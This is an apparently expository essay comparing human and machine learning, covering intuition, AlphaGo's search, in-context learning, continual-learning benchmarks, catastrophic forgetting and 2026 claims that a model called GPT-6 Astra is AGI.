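Remembering a position is different from choosing a move, so these experiments don't directly test intuition about moves. *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996) connects the two by arguing that recognition explains how masters can play well in very fast games, when they have little time to look ahead. If that is right, a chess master's intuition comes largely from training, and the claim that intuition is not training is true only in the sense that she isn't training when she uses it.

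### When practice produces good intuition

Klein had studied firefighting commanders who made good decisions under pressure, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them through practice and good feedback.

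Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions, and some of them could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test did. Experts who make long-term political forecasts do not meet them, because events on that scale are too complex to predict. In one large study, these experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein count bridge and poker as regular environments because skilled players make better bets, even though luck decides many hands, and by the same reasoning hearts would count too.

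Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and he was usually right. But he checked his hunches by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. A neural network trained on his ward's records would have learned the same false lesson. The two conditions apply to machines as well as people, because a network can't learn a pattern that its data doesn't contain.

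Some intuitions arise without the relevant practice. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students at leading American universities got this wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective ones. People can't tell from how certain they feel whether an intuition comes from skill or from a misleading shortcut.

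This is a problem for the claim that people learn new tasks by intuition. Nobody has had a chance to learn a new card game's cues on the first evening. A player's hunches will be good where the game resembles others she has played, and may be bad where it doesn't, as when the players in Dubey and colleagues' experiment assumed that the princess was the goal. She brings a prior, in Chollet's sense. Some of it may be inborn, like infants' expectations about how objects move, but much of it comes from earlier practice at other things. Her first evening is therefore more like a pretrained model's first attempt than the argument implies.

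### Know-how and rules

Another version of the argument is that skilled people know things that no one could write down. In the 1960s, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and said that we can know more than we can tell. For instance, we can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but usually can't explain how.

In their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that beginners follow rules but experts mostly don't. A learner driver may change gear at set speeds, while an experienced driver responds to the whole situation without consulting a rule. The brothers concluded that programmers could not reproduce expertise by interviewing experts and turning their answers into rules, as many companies were then trying to do.

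The nurses' experience partly supports this view. At first they couldn't say how they recognised the infections, but researchers identified a range of cues by asking them about particular cases. Some of the cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers used the cues to create a training programme for new nurses. So people can sometimes put tacit knowledge into words with help, though a list of cues may not capture everything an experienced nurse notices.

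Deep Blue, a chess program with written rules, could search so many positions that it beat the best human player without reproducing his know-how. But what experts know is hard to write down, which is still a good reason to expect rules alone to fail at tasks like recognising faces, where search helps little.

This objection is much weaker against trained networks, because they can be trained without anyone stating the know-how. The chess network learned from Stockfish's moves, and even its builders can't tell from its weights why it chooses a move. A network does follow exact rules of arithmetic, but an expert couldn't state or follow those rules.

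In a 1988 essay, the Dreyfus brothers were more hopeful about neural networks than about programmed rules, but they doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had similar needs and a similar body. Without these, it might find similarities between situations that people would not, or miss ones that people find obvious. The altered riddles give this some support, since many models treated a plain question as a trick while most people did not. But their objection is to how a network generalises, and it leaves open whether a network can have skills that no one can state.

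### AlphaGo's suggestions and its search

Go players often describe good moves as feeling right, and the game has too many possible continuations for a program to search the way Deep Blue searched chess. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo combined a trained network that suggested moves with a search that checked them.

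DeepMind first trained the network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. In positions from other games, its top-ranked move matched the human player's 57% of the time. The network then improved by playing against versions of itself. Without search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, then one of the strongest freely available Go programs. By Simon's account this is very close to intuition, because the network uses what is stored in its weights to produce a move at once, without reasons.

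A separate value network estimated who would win from a given position. The search used both networks. To decide which move to explore next, it picked the one with the highest value of roughly

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

where Q is the average result of the continuations it has tried after that move, P is the probability that the network gave the move, N is how often the search has tried it, and c sets how much the suggestion counts. Let c be 1, and suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.4 and move B 0.1. Before the search has tried either, A comes first. After nine tries with an average result of 0.45, A's total is 0.45 + 0.04 = 0.49. If B has been tried once with a result of 0.5, its total is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, so the search explores B next. The network's first impression directs the search at the start and matters less as results come in.

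Klein had expected the fire commanders to compare two options, but they usually thought of only one. They imagined carrying it out and looked for problems. If they found one, they changed the plan, and if that didn't work, they went on to the next idea. AlphaGo examined far more possibilities, but it also combined quick suggestions with a slower check.

Emotion may be the human counterpart of the value network. Sutskever told Patel about a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions help people judge how well things are going, partly because evolution built them in. One case recalled in an interview can't establish this. If Sutskever is right, people start any new task with a rough sense of whether they are doing well, while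 AlphaGo had to learn to evaluate positions in Go and could not use that ability for anything else.

### Records of behaviour and results of actions

AlphaGo learned partly by copying people and partly from the results of its own play. Researchers who say that language models lack experience are usually referring to the difference between these two ways of learning.

When a network learns the card game hearts from expert plays, its training doesn't use the score of the hand. If every expert makes the same mistake, the network will copy it, and the training data doesn't include what would have happened if someone had played a different card. A reinforcement learner can play that card and observe how it affects the score.

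A model that copies a person's judgments can still be more accurate than that person. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher, Lewis Goldberg, fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's decisions. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, probably because clinicians are inconsistent and may judge the same case differently on another day. Each model kept the clinician's usual approach without the random variation, but it could not correct a mistake that the clinician made every time.

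AlphaGo used both kinds of learning. Its search worked better with move suggestions from the network trained only on human games, possibly because people try a wider variety of moves. Its value network worked better when trained on games played by the version that had improved by playing itself. AlphaZero later learned without human games.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want AI in general to move in that direction. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They define experience as data that a system generates by interacting with its environment, and they expect it eventually to dwarf human data. They make three main arguments:

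- Developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system.
- New theorems and technologies lie outside what people already know, so no record contains them.
- If human experts decide which answers deserve a reward, a system can't discover strategies that the experts fail to appreciate.

Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with proof-checking software. They also imagine a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago, which would have used Newton's physics. People moved beyond both ways of thinking by testing predictions against the world.

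As a remedy, Silver and Sutton propose rewarding systems for the consequences of their actions. Developers of a health assistant could measure the user's sleep and resting heart rate instead of having an expert rate its advice. A person can still supply the measurement, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it tasted good. An expert who approves the recipe has only predicted the result. Silver and Sutton also want systems to learn over months or years, as people do, rather than start over with each conversation.

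The historical example supports testing ideas against the world, but it doesn't show that human records limit a learner. Newton's successors learned his physics from books before they improved on it. AlphaProof also had unusually good feedback, because its software could check any proof automatically and almost at once. Silver and Sutton give reducing carbon dioxide as a possible goal, with measured levels as the reward. A system would have to wait years to see the effect of one policy, and many other things would affect the levels in the meantime. Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, it would be hard to acquire good judgement from such feedback. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system could learn to predict the consequences of its actions and use those predictions to plan, but it would still need enough results to make the predictions accurate.

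### Sutton and Javed on human data

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed made a broader case in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), an interview with two of the firm's investors. Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in the argument because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that keep learning from experience.

The argument starts from the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains other minds. Whatever a system has learned is therefore a rough approximation, and the system has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Sutton thinks the internet helped language models at first by letting them use enormous computing power, but he expects it to hold them back because it is finite.

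Developers hope to get around this limit with synthetic data, which software generates for training. Sutton calls that "a big mistake". Javed asks who would produce the data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday. His example is a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Engineers would have to work out how such a drone should fly before they could generate useful data, but they wouldn't have to do this for a drone that learned from its own flights.

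One of the investors, Sonya Huang, objected that self-driving car companies have trained their systems largely in simulation with good results. Javed replied that a team of engineers had to build the simulation, notice where it differed from real roads and correct it. He would rather have the system learn its own simulation and correct it from experience. He concedes that simulation works, but shows that people are still doing part of the learning.

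Sutton also argues that no animal learns from labelled examples, because nobody can show it which muscles to move. Huang said that school is full of labelled examples. Sutton answered that a teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris but can't tell her how to move her tongue to say it, so she has to discover that for herself. Javed added that if he moved his own mouth and tongue exactly as Sutton does, he would make a very different sound.

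This shows that people need trial and error even to imitate, whereas in pretraining the training data contains exactly the output the model should produce. But like a language model, the pupil learned from someone else that Paris is the capital of France, rather than discovering it by trial and error.

### Where people copy and machines experiment

Sutton calls school a tiny fraction of what people learn, and points out that squirrels manage without it. That may be true of seeing and walking, but a definition of AGI that covers accounting and medicine largely concerns things people learn from others. Alfred Lin, the other investor, observed that the human brain has hardly changed in 10,000 years, and that schooling passes on what people have found out in that time much faster than he could have rediscovered it. Javed agreed, and said that a system should also learn from human culture as part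 of its experience. Silver and Sutton make a similar concession when they say that a dog learns entirely from experience, although much of that experience involves people.

Machines, for their part, no longer learn only from records. Companies now put a great deal of computing into reinforcement learning, and coding models run their programs and learn from what happens. As The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* notes, the technology behind AlphaGo is also behind the newer reasoning models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its model developed problem-solving strategies when given rewards for success rather than instruction in how to solve the problems. People and machines both learn in both ways:

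| | From other people's behaviour or instruction | From the results of their own actions |
|---|---|---|
| People | Reading a rulebook, watching an expert | Learning to walk, playing practice hands |
| Machines | Pretraining, AlphaGo's training on human games | AlphaGo's self-play, AlphaProof's attempts at proofs |

A general contrast between human experience and machine training therefore fails, as the one between intuition and training did. People and machines still differ greatly in when they learn, how much data they need and who chooses their experience.

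People learn a task while doing it. Javed mentions patients who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, replacing a lifelong habit. A language model normally does its lasting learning before release. What it picks up from a conversation may also count as experience, since Silver and Sutton's definition of reinforcement learning includes adapting to feedback in the context window. But in the later interview, Sutton dismissed that kind of adaptation because the weights never change.

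The difference in quantity is easiest to see in games. A chess player who saw a new position every ten seconds for 10,000 hours would see 3.6 million. AlphaGo's network trained on 30 million Go positions before it began to play against itself. In other skills, people may have a head start. Sutskever told Patel that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but that evolution may have prepared human vision for the task. He said he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five. He doubts that evolution did the same for maths and coding, which are too recent. Since people still learn those from far less data than models do, he infers that people have a better way of learning, not only better priors. The inference is plausible but not secure, because maths may draw on older abilities, such as reasoning about space and quantity.

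People also have more say in what they practise than models do. A hearts player who keeps losing with the queen of spades can decide to play a few hands to find out when to give it up. She can tell that she needs the practice without anyone grading each card, much as Sutskever's teenage driver can sense how badly he is driving. In reinforcement learning, the model chooses its actions, but developers usually choose the tasks and rewards and decide when training ends. Human learners don't have complete control either, as Lin showed when he remarked that his parents had forced him to go to school.

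## Whether a system that stops training can still learn

Sutton's dismissal of in-context learning rests on a short argument:

1. A deployed model's weights stay fixed while people use it.
2. Learning requires a lasting change in the learner.
3. A deployed model therefore doesn't learn.

The conclusion follows only if nothing outside the weights can hold a lasting change. But a company can save a conversation, or have the model write notes, and give that text back to the model a week later. The combination of model and saved text has then changed in a lasting way, even though the model itself has not. Whether the system has learned depends on whether the saved text counts as part of the learner, a question like the one about AlphaZero and its engineers.

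"Lasting" is also vague. A student who crams for an exam and forgets everything by summer still learned the material. By the same reasoning, a model that gets better at a card game over an evening has learned something, even if the improvement is gone the next day.

The name "in-context learning" doesn't settle the question either. *Nested Learning* (2025) defines it as a model's ability to adapt itself to a given context and learn from it, which assumes that the model is learning.

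Khurram Javed gave a more careful version of the argument in the Sequoia Capital interview. He accepts that new context changes a model's state, but he thinks the model learned how to respond to different states during training and is only applying what it learned. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes the same arrangement as two loops, with training as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner one.

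Javed is right that the outer loop fixes how the inner loop works, but as Turing pointed out, a machine with fixed rules can still learn by changing lesser ones. In a deployed model, the weights are the fixed rules, and what the model picks up from the context serves as the lesser rules.

A context can even have the same effect as a change in the weights, as Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed mathematically. One part of a language model mixes information from the context into a signal, and the next part multiplies the signal by its weights. Suppose the signal is 3 and the weight is 2, so the result is 6. If the context raises the signal to 4.5, the result is 9. Leaving the context out and raising the weight to 3 also gives 9. In a real network the signal is a list of numbers, a without the context and a′ with it, and the weights form a grid W. A change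 to the weights that has the same effect is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is the list a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries.

So a model can behave as if it had been trained a little when it hasn't. But the formula contains a, so each new input corresponds to a different change in the weights, whereas training makes one change that has to work for every later input. The effect also disappears when the context is gone.

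### The patient H.M.

In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy, by removing much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of his brain. Molaison, known to psychologists as H.M., had fewer seizures afterwards but could form almost no lasting memories of facts or events. He could still reason, and two years after the operation he scored 112 on an intelligence test, slightly higher than before.

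H.M. could keep something in mind while he attended to it. He once remembered the number 584 for about 15 minutes by repeatedly working through a calculation with its digits, then forgot it when his attention shifted. He could also learn physical skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer mistakes over three days of practice, although he didn't remember having done it before.

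A language model without notes resembles Drexler's scientist with amnesia. H.M., a real person with amnesia, could still improve through practice, which the model can't do. With notes, the model can keep facts, which H.M. mostly couldn't, but practice still doesn't change its underlying skills.

H.M. was intelligent by any everyday standard, but he had 27 years of normal memory to draw on. His case shows that someone can use intelligence without forming new lasting memories of facts, but it doesn't show that anyone could develop intelligence that way. Pretraining is similar to those 27 years because it supplies the knowledge that a language model later reasons with.

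He is a harder case for definitions based on learning. He could not have trained as an accountant, because he would have forgotten each day's lessons by the next. If general intelligence means being able to learn any job, he lost it in the operation, even though he kept most of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. He did still learn some facts. After years in a house he had moved to after the operation, he could draw its floor plan.

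### One office job, learned in three ways

Suppose a company hires someone to check suppliers' invoices. On her first morning she reads the handbook and asks about anything unclear. In her second week, her manager mentions that one supplier lists prices in cents. She remembers this, and when another supplier's total looks a hundred times too high, she suspects the same cause. After six months, she often notices that an invoice is wrong before she can say why. Nobody has to design a course to teach her any of this. Patel similarly observed to Sutskever that new researchers pick up a mentor's way of thinking from conversations and from reading the mentor's code.

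A language model could do the job by keeping the handbook, every invoice so far and every correction in its context window. The remark about cents takes effect at once, and the model can apply it to other suppliers. But with 40 invoices a day at 1,500 tokens each, the record would fill a window of a million tokens in about 17 working days. If the model reprocessed the whole record for each invoice, it would handle over 300 million tokens in that time. Providers can reduce this computation by storing intermediate results, but the window still fills up.

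Notes last longer. After the correction, the model writes down that this supplier uses cents, and software supplies the note whenever one of the supplier's invoices arrives. Someone can read the note, correct it or give it to another copy of the model. But the model has to identify the remark as worth recording, and the software has to find the note at the right moment. If a second supplier also uses cents, a search for that supplier's name won't bring up the note about the first. The recruit's feeling that an invoice looks wrong is also hard to write down.

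The third way is to train the model overnight on the day's corrected invoices. The next morning it handles the cents correctly without a reminder, and it may also be generally better at detecting suspicious totals. But it may equally have started to read cents into totals that have none, or become worse at writing emails. Nobody can delete a mistaken lesson from the weights as they could delete a note.

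| | Context window | Notes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The length of the window | Almost unlimited, but the model can use only what goes into the window | Large, but shared with everything else the model knows |
| Persistence | Until the session ends or the text is dropped | Until someone deletes or changes them | Until later training overwrites them |
| Cost | Processing the record again at each use | Writing and searching, plus processing what is found | Mostly the training |
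| Combination with old knowledge | Possible for anything in the window | Possible once the right note is found | Can affect any later answer, for better or worse |

The recruit uses all three. She keeps the current invoice in mind, writes some things down and changes with practice. She differs in that she moves lessons from one of these to another without anyone's help.

### Learning from examples in the context

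Researchers have disagreed about how much a model learns from examples in its input. Some compared the process to a general-purpose learning algorithm, while others argued that models don't learn how the examples relate to their labels. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024) took a middle position in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*.

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, started from a formal definition. In the theory of probably approximately correct learning, a learner has learned a task if, with high probability, it makes few errors on new cases:

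Pr[error ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the error rate the examiner will tolerate and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. De Wynter requires the learner to meet this standard even if the new cases are distributed differently from the examples. The definition doesn't specify how the learner stores what it learned, so fixed weights don't disqualify a model. He concluded that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, and that experiments are needed to determine how well it works.

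He tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two smaller models on nine tasks and collected 1.89 million predictions from each model. One task was to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of zeros, so the right answer for 0110 is yes. Others involved checking a route through a maze or the balance of a vending machine. He used artificial symbols to stop the models from relying on what they already knew, and gave them up to 100 worked examples.

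Some results look like learning. Accuracy rose steadily with more examples and peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful often assumed to be enough. With many examples, the models did as well or nearly as well when random words replaced the instructions, so they must have been inferring the task from the examples. Changing the order of the examples made little difference.

Other results were much weaker. Accuracy dropped as the test cases became less like the examples, especially when the prompt told the model to reason in steps. Average accuracy on closely related tasks differed by as much as 31%. On half the tasks, the models were less accurate on average than simple traditional methods such as decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. De Wynter concluded that the models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt, and that this is a form of learning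 but not a robust one.

That conclusion applies to models from 2024 or earlier, each answering in a single call. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which could count the zeros one by one. His standard is also demanding, since a recruit who has seen only domestic invoices will do worse on foreign ones too. The artificial symbols removed the prior knowledge that people and models normally use when they learn.

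### Learning from unfamiliar documents

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use unfamiliar material that, like an office handbook, contains explanations as well as examples. Experts wrote 500 contexts, including the laws of an invented country, the manual for a new product and data from experiments. To keep the answers out of pretraining, they made material up, altered real facts or chose very obscure subjects. Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the 1,899 tasks that came with them.

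With the context, the ten models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The models did worst on tasks that required finding a pattern in data or working within a simulation, solving 11.8% of them on average. Scores also fell as the input got longer, with Claude Opus 4.5 dropping by more than 20 percentage points between the shortest inputs and the longest.

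In one task, a user wants a drone to carry hazardous material in gusty wind and tells the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command because it wasn't in the manual. But the safe alternative it wrote left out the airspace request that the manual requires, and the drone's number and destination. The response met two of the four requirements and got no credit.

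This strict marking may make the models' work look worse than it was. A task has 16.6 requirements on average, and an answer has to meet all of them. If the requirements were independent, a model that met 92% of them would solve only about 24% of the tasks. Real requirements aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but GPT-5.1's score of 23.7% doesn't mean that it failed to learn three-quarters of the material. Some failures weren't about learning. About 35% of its unsuccessful answers had formatting errors, although more than half ignored something in the context and more than 60% misused something in it.

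*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve existing methods for helping models with these tasks and found that they did little better than just giving the model the whole context. It also traced 95.5% of the specification items it examined to something in the task or context, usually an explicit statement, so missing information doesn't seem to be the main problem.

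Dou and colleagues tested models that were current in early 2026. Stronger models have come out since, but a newer version may not do better. GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1% of the tasks, partly because it lost track of causal chains in long contexts and broke rules stated there.

### Context and notes over a series of tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model gets better at a job with experience, which the separate, similarly named CL-bench does not. It gave models series of related problems in six fields, including disease forecasting, programming and poker against an opponent with a fixed weakness.

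The database series resembles the invoice job. A model answers 40 questions about product reviews in an unfamiliar database, where prices are in cents for electronics and dollars for other goods. It scores higher if it uses fewer queries. Halfway through, someone reorganises the database, so some of what the model has found out is no longer true.

A strong model could do well at this without learning anything along the way. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. They defined its gain as

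gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%.

| System | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which shortens long records | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
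| Notes the model maintains | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which stores and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notes the model maintains | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

All of these systems improved with experience while their weights were fixed, which is evidence against the claim that a deployed model can't learn. But they achieved only about a quarter or less of the possible improvement. Many held on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. In the medical studies, none found the pattern that experts had confirmed could be learned.

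Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full context works better than dedicated memory systems. The evidence for this is clearer in overall scores than in gains. In the paper, Mem0 and the full context had practically the same gain with GPT-5.4, but on the leaderboard that accompanies the test, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Mem0 has the larger gain, 22.4% compared with 18.9%. The leaderboard also lists a gain of 15.6% for GPT-5.4's own notes, twice the figure in the paper. The order of the systems is therefore uncertain, although ACE does badly in both the paper and the leaderboard.

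The two kinds of memory seem to have different strengths. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, notes helped most when the conditions had just changed and the system had to rely on older lessons. Full context and Claude Code adapted faster once feedback arrived under the new conditions. Someone choosing a system for the invoice job would want both.

Each series contains 12 to 120 problems, few enough to favour full context. A job that lasts for months would produce far more material than a context window can hold, so the system would have to select what to keep. On ARC-AGI-3, too, models did much better when the harness preserved their reasoning between moves. None of the systems in Continual Learning Bench updated its weights, so the results can't show whether doing so would work better.

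### Why training during use damages old knowledge

A model could instead be trained a little after each new experience, but Javed told Sequoia Capital that updating a whole model on a single example harms everything it knew before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

A network with two weights shows how learning a new example can make a network forget an old one. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights are 1. It has learned to give 2 for the input (1, 1), and now it has to learn to give 3 for (1, 0). Because x₂ is zero in the new example, changing w₂ has no effect on the output, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now gives the right answer for (1, 0), but it gives 4 instead of 2 for (1, 1).

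With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, the network would have answered both examples correctly, so it could have learned the new one without forgetting the old. Training missed this solution because it used only the new example. If the old example had been included, training would have corrected both weights. Developers can therefore reduce forgetting by mixing old data with new, but this takes a lot of computation when the old data is a language model's entire training set.

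Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He would give every weight its own step size, the number that controls how far training moves it, and have the system learn these sizes. Most would be tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that should change. This protects old knowledge if other weights are free to hold the new lesson. The two-weight network has no free weights. Only w₁ can affect the new answer, so a tiny step size for w₁ would prevent the network from learning it.

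### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of picture apart. The later tasks were no harder, but in one test accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the series to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers.

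A network starts with random weights, which give its units (the small calculators that make up each layer) a wide variety of responses. Training reduces that variety. Some units end up outputting zero for every input, and ordinary training can't make them respond again, because they still output zero after a small change to their weights.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy is continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard way of calculating how each weight affects the error. The new version adds a few steps:

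1. Train the network as usual, and keep a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the output.
2. At intervals, pick a very small fraction of the least useful units that have been in place for some time.
3. Give those units new random incoming weights, and set their outgoing weights to zero so that they don't disturb the network at first.
4. Continue training, which builds on the new units that turn out to help.

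This kept the networks able to learn over the whole series. It doesn't by itself prevent forgetting, so Sutton wants to combine it with separate step sizes. He says he and Javed hope to do this in the next couple of years. Javed doubts that the combination could be added to an existing language model, because the system has to learn how to learn from the start. They would need to train a new large model this way to find out whether the combination works at that scale.

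### Two methods for updating a language model

Asawa and colleagues cite several recent methods that change a language model's weights but did not test them. One is SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2025. It has the model write its own study material:

1. The model receives a passage and writes out statements that follow from it.
2. Software trains the model on those statements.
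3. The updated model answers questions without seeing the passage.

Reinforcement learning first rewards the model for writing statements that lead to better answers. The model got 33.5% of the questions right after training on a passage alone, and 47.0% after also training on its own statements. But as it trained on one passage after another, it became worse at questions about the earlier ones.

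Also in 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues proposed sparse memory finetuning to reduce forgetting. Their network includes a very large table of memory slots and uses only a few of them for each token. To teach the network a new fact, training changes only the slots that it uses heavily for that fact but rarely for ordinary text. This is similar to Sutton's idea of letting most weights barely change.

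To measure how much the network forgot, the researchers taught it new facts and then retested it on other general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after training that could change every weight, by 71% with a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and by 11% with sparse memory finetuning. The network learned about as many of the new facts with sparse memory finetuning as with the other two methods.

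These results suggest that forgetting depends heavily on which weights training changes, but they come from small models learning facts. Changing the weights is least necessary for learning facts, because they can be written down. An invoice clerk's facts would fit in a page of notes, but the notes would not capture her practised ability to spot a wrong total.

Some companies already update their models with data from use, but not separately for each user. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sonya Huang and Javed gave the example of Cursor, a programming tool that keeps updating its code-completion model after release. As Javed understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and makes a single update from all of it. Training on a large batch avoids the damage that training on one example would do, but it also means that one customer can't teach the model anything specific without competing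 with everyone else. Huang said that in other products, users typically share the skills in the weights, and any personal information goes into the context.

### Whether longer contexts and better notes could be enough

Continual learning is central to Sutskever's idea of a superintelligence that starts out like an eager fifteen-year-old. But he didn't tell Patel how such a system would store what it learned, so his view doesn't require changing the weights.

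Sutton's view requires the weights to keep changing. When Huang asked whether changing a small number of them would be enough, Sutton replied that a model forms many new concepts during its original training, and that this shouldn't happen only once. On this view, context lets a model apply the concepts it already has, while training can give it new ones. Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in the context, as long as the weights can change too.

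Dou and colleagues argue the opposite, that a model which learns well from context can specialise immediately, without the expense of training or the risk of forgetting. Their results show that models were far from doing this reliably in early 2026, so the argument depends on models improving. Improvement is reasonable to expect, since developers can train models to use contexts better, as they did in the translation experiments that included Kalamang.

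Fixed weights also have a practical advantage. Sutton acknowledges that a language model's knowledge stays correct partly because people check it during post-training and then freeze it. A model that kept changing would need a way to keep its knowledge consistent, and he calls building a mind that can do this his company's biggest ambition. An employer might prefer a clerk whose lessons are all stored in a file, because someone can inspect them.

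The disagreement is hardest to resolve for skills. A beginner with a book of 50,000 chess patterns beside the board would not play like a master, because she couldn't find the right page in time. A language model can process a whole book at once, so it might not have this problem, but the models in CL-bench often overlooked information in their context. Asawa and colleagues hope that others will enter weight-updating systems in Continual Learning Bench. If the same model took the test once with a full context, once with notes and once with changing weights, comparing the gains would show which way of retaining lessons helps most on those tasks.

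## How the verdict on one system changes with the definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model qualified as AGI. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, Brockman left readers to decide and added, "I think we're there." Constantin wrote that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. This definition is looser than the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires autonomy and concerns valuable work.

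Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* quotes the rest of his post, which was mostly about hardware. He wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that another 400,000 were about to come online. Nvidia sells those processors, so Huang, like Brockman, had a commercial interest in the claim. The article explained AGI as a system that could adapt to completely unfamiliar domains without task-specific training. This learning definition came from the news agency, not from Huang.

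AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Both had been more specific earlier in the year. In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), he meant an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at 0%. The same article quotes Brockman as saying he was "70 to 80% there". He expected an AGI to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, though still unevenly. These standards differ so much that the two men may have been making different claims in September.

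Newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, have scored higher than Astra on some tests. Astra is still the most useful test case because the public argument was about that model.

### Verdicts on Astra

On 10 September, the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, published a comparison of Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, including Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test and the Levels of AGI. It said that no test was generally accepted, and that nobody had evaluated Astra on some of the relevant abilities. It relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design.

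The AGI Society also distinguished Astra from OpenAI's other models. Within days of the two men's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society therefore treated the proof as evidence of what OpenAI was developing, not of what Astra could do alone. Someone asking whether OpenAI has built an AGI might reasonably count both models, as one might count AlphaZero's engineers as part of the learner.

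| To be an AGI, a system must | Closest evidence about Astra | What is missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do things its designers never planned | It worked out unfamiliar games | Little, since the bar is low | Yes |
| Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Scores on computer and professional tasks | Comparisons with workers, and physical work | Not shown |
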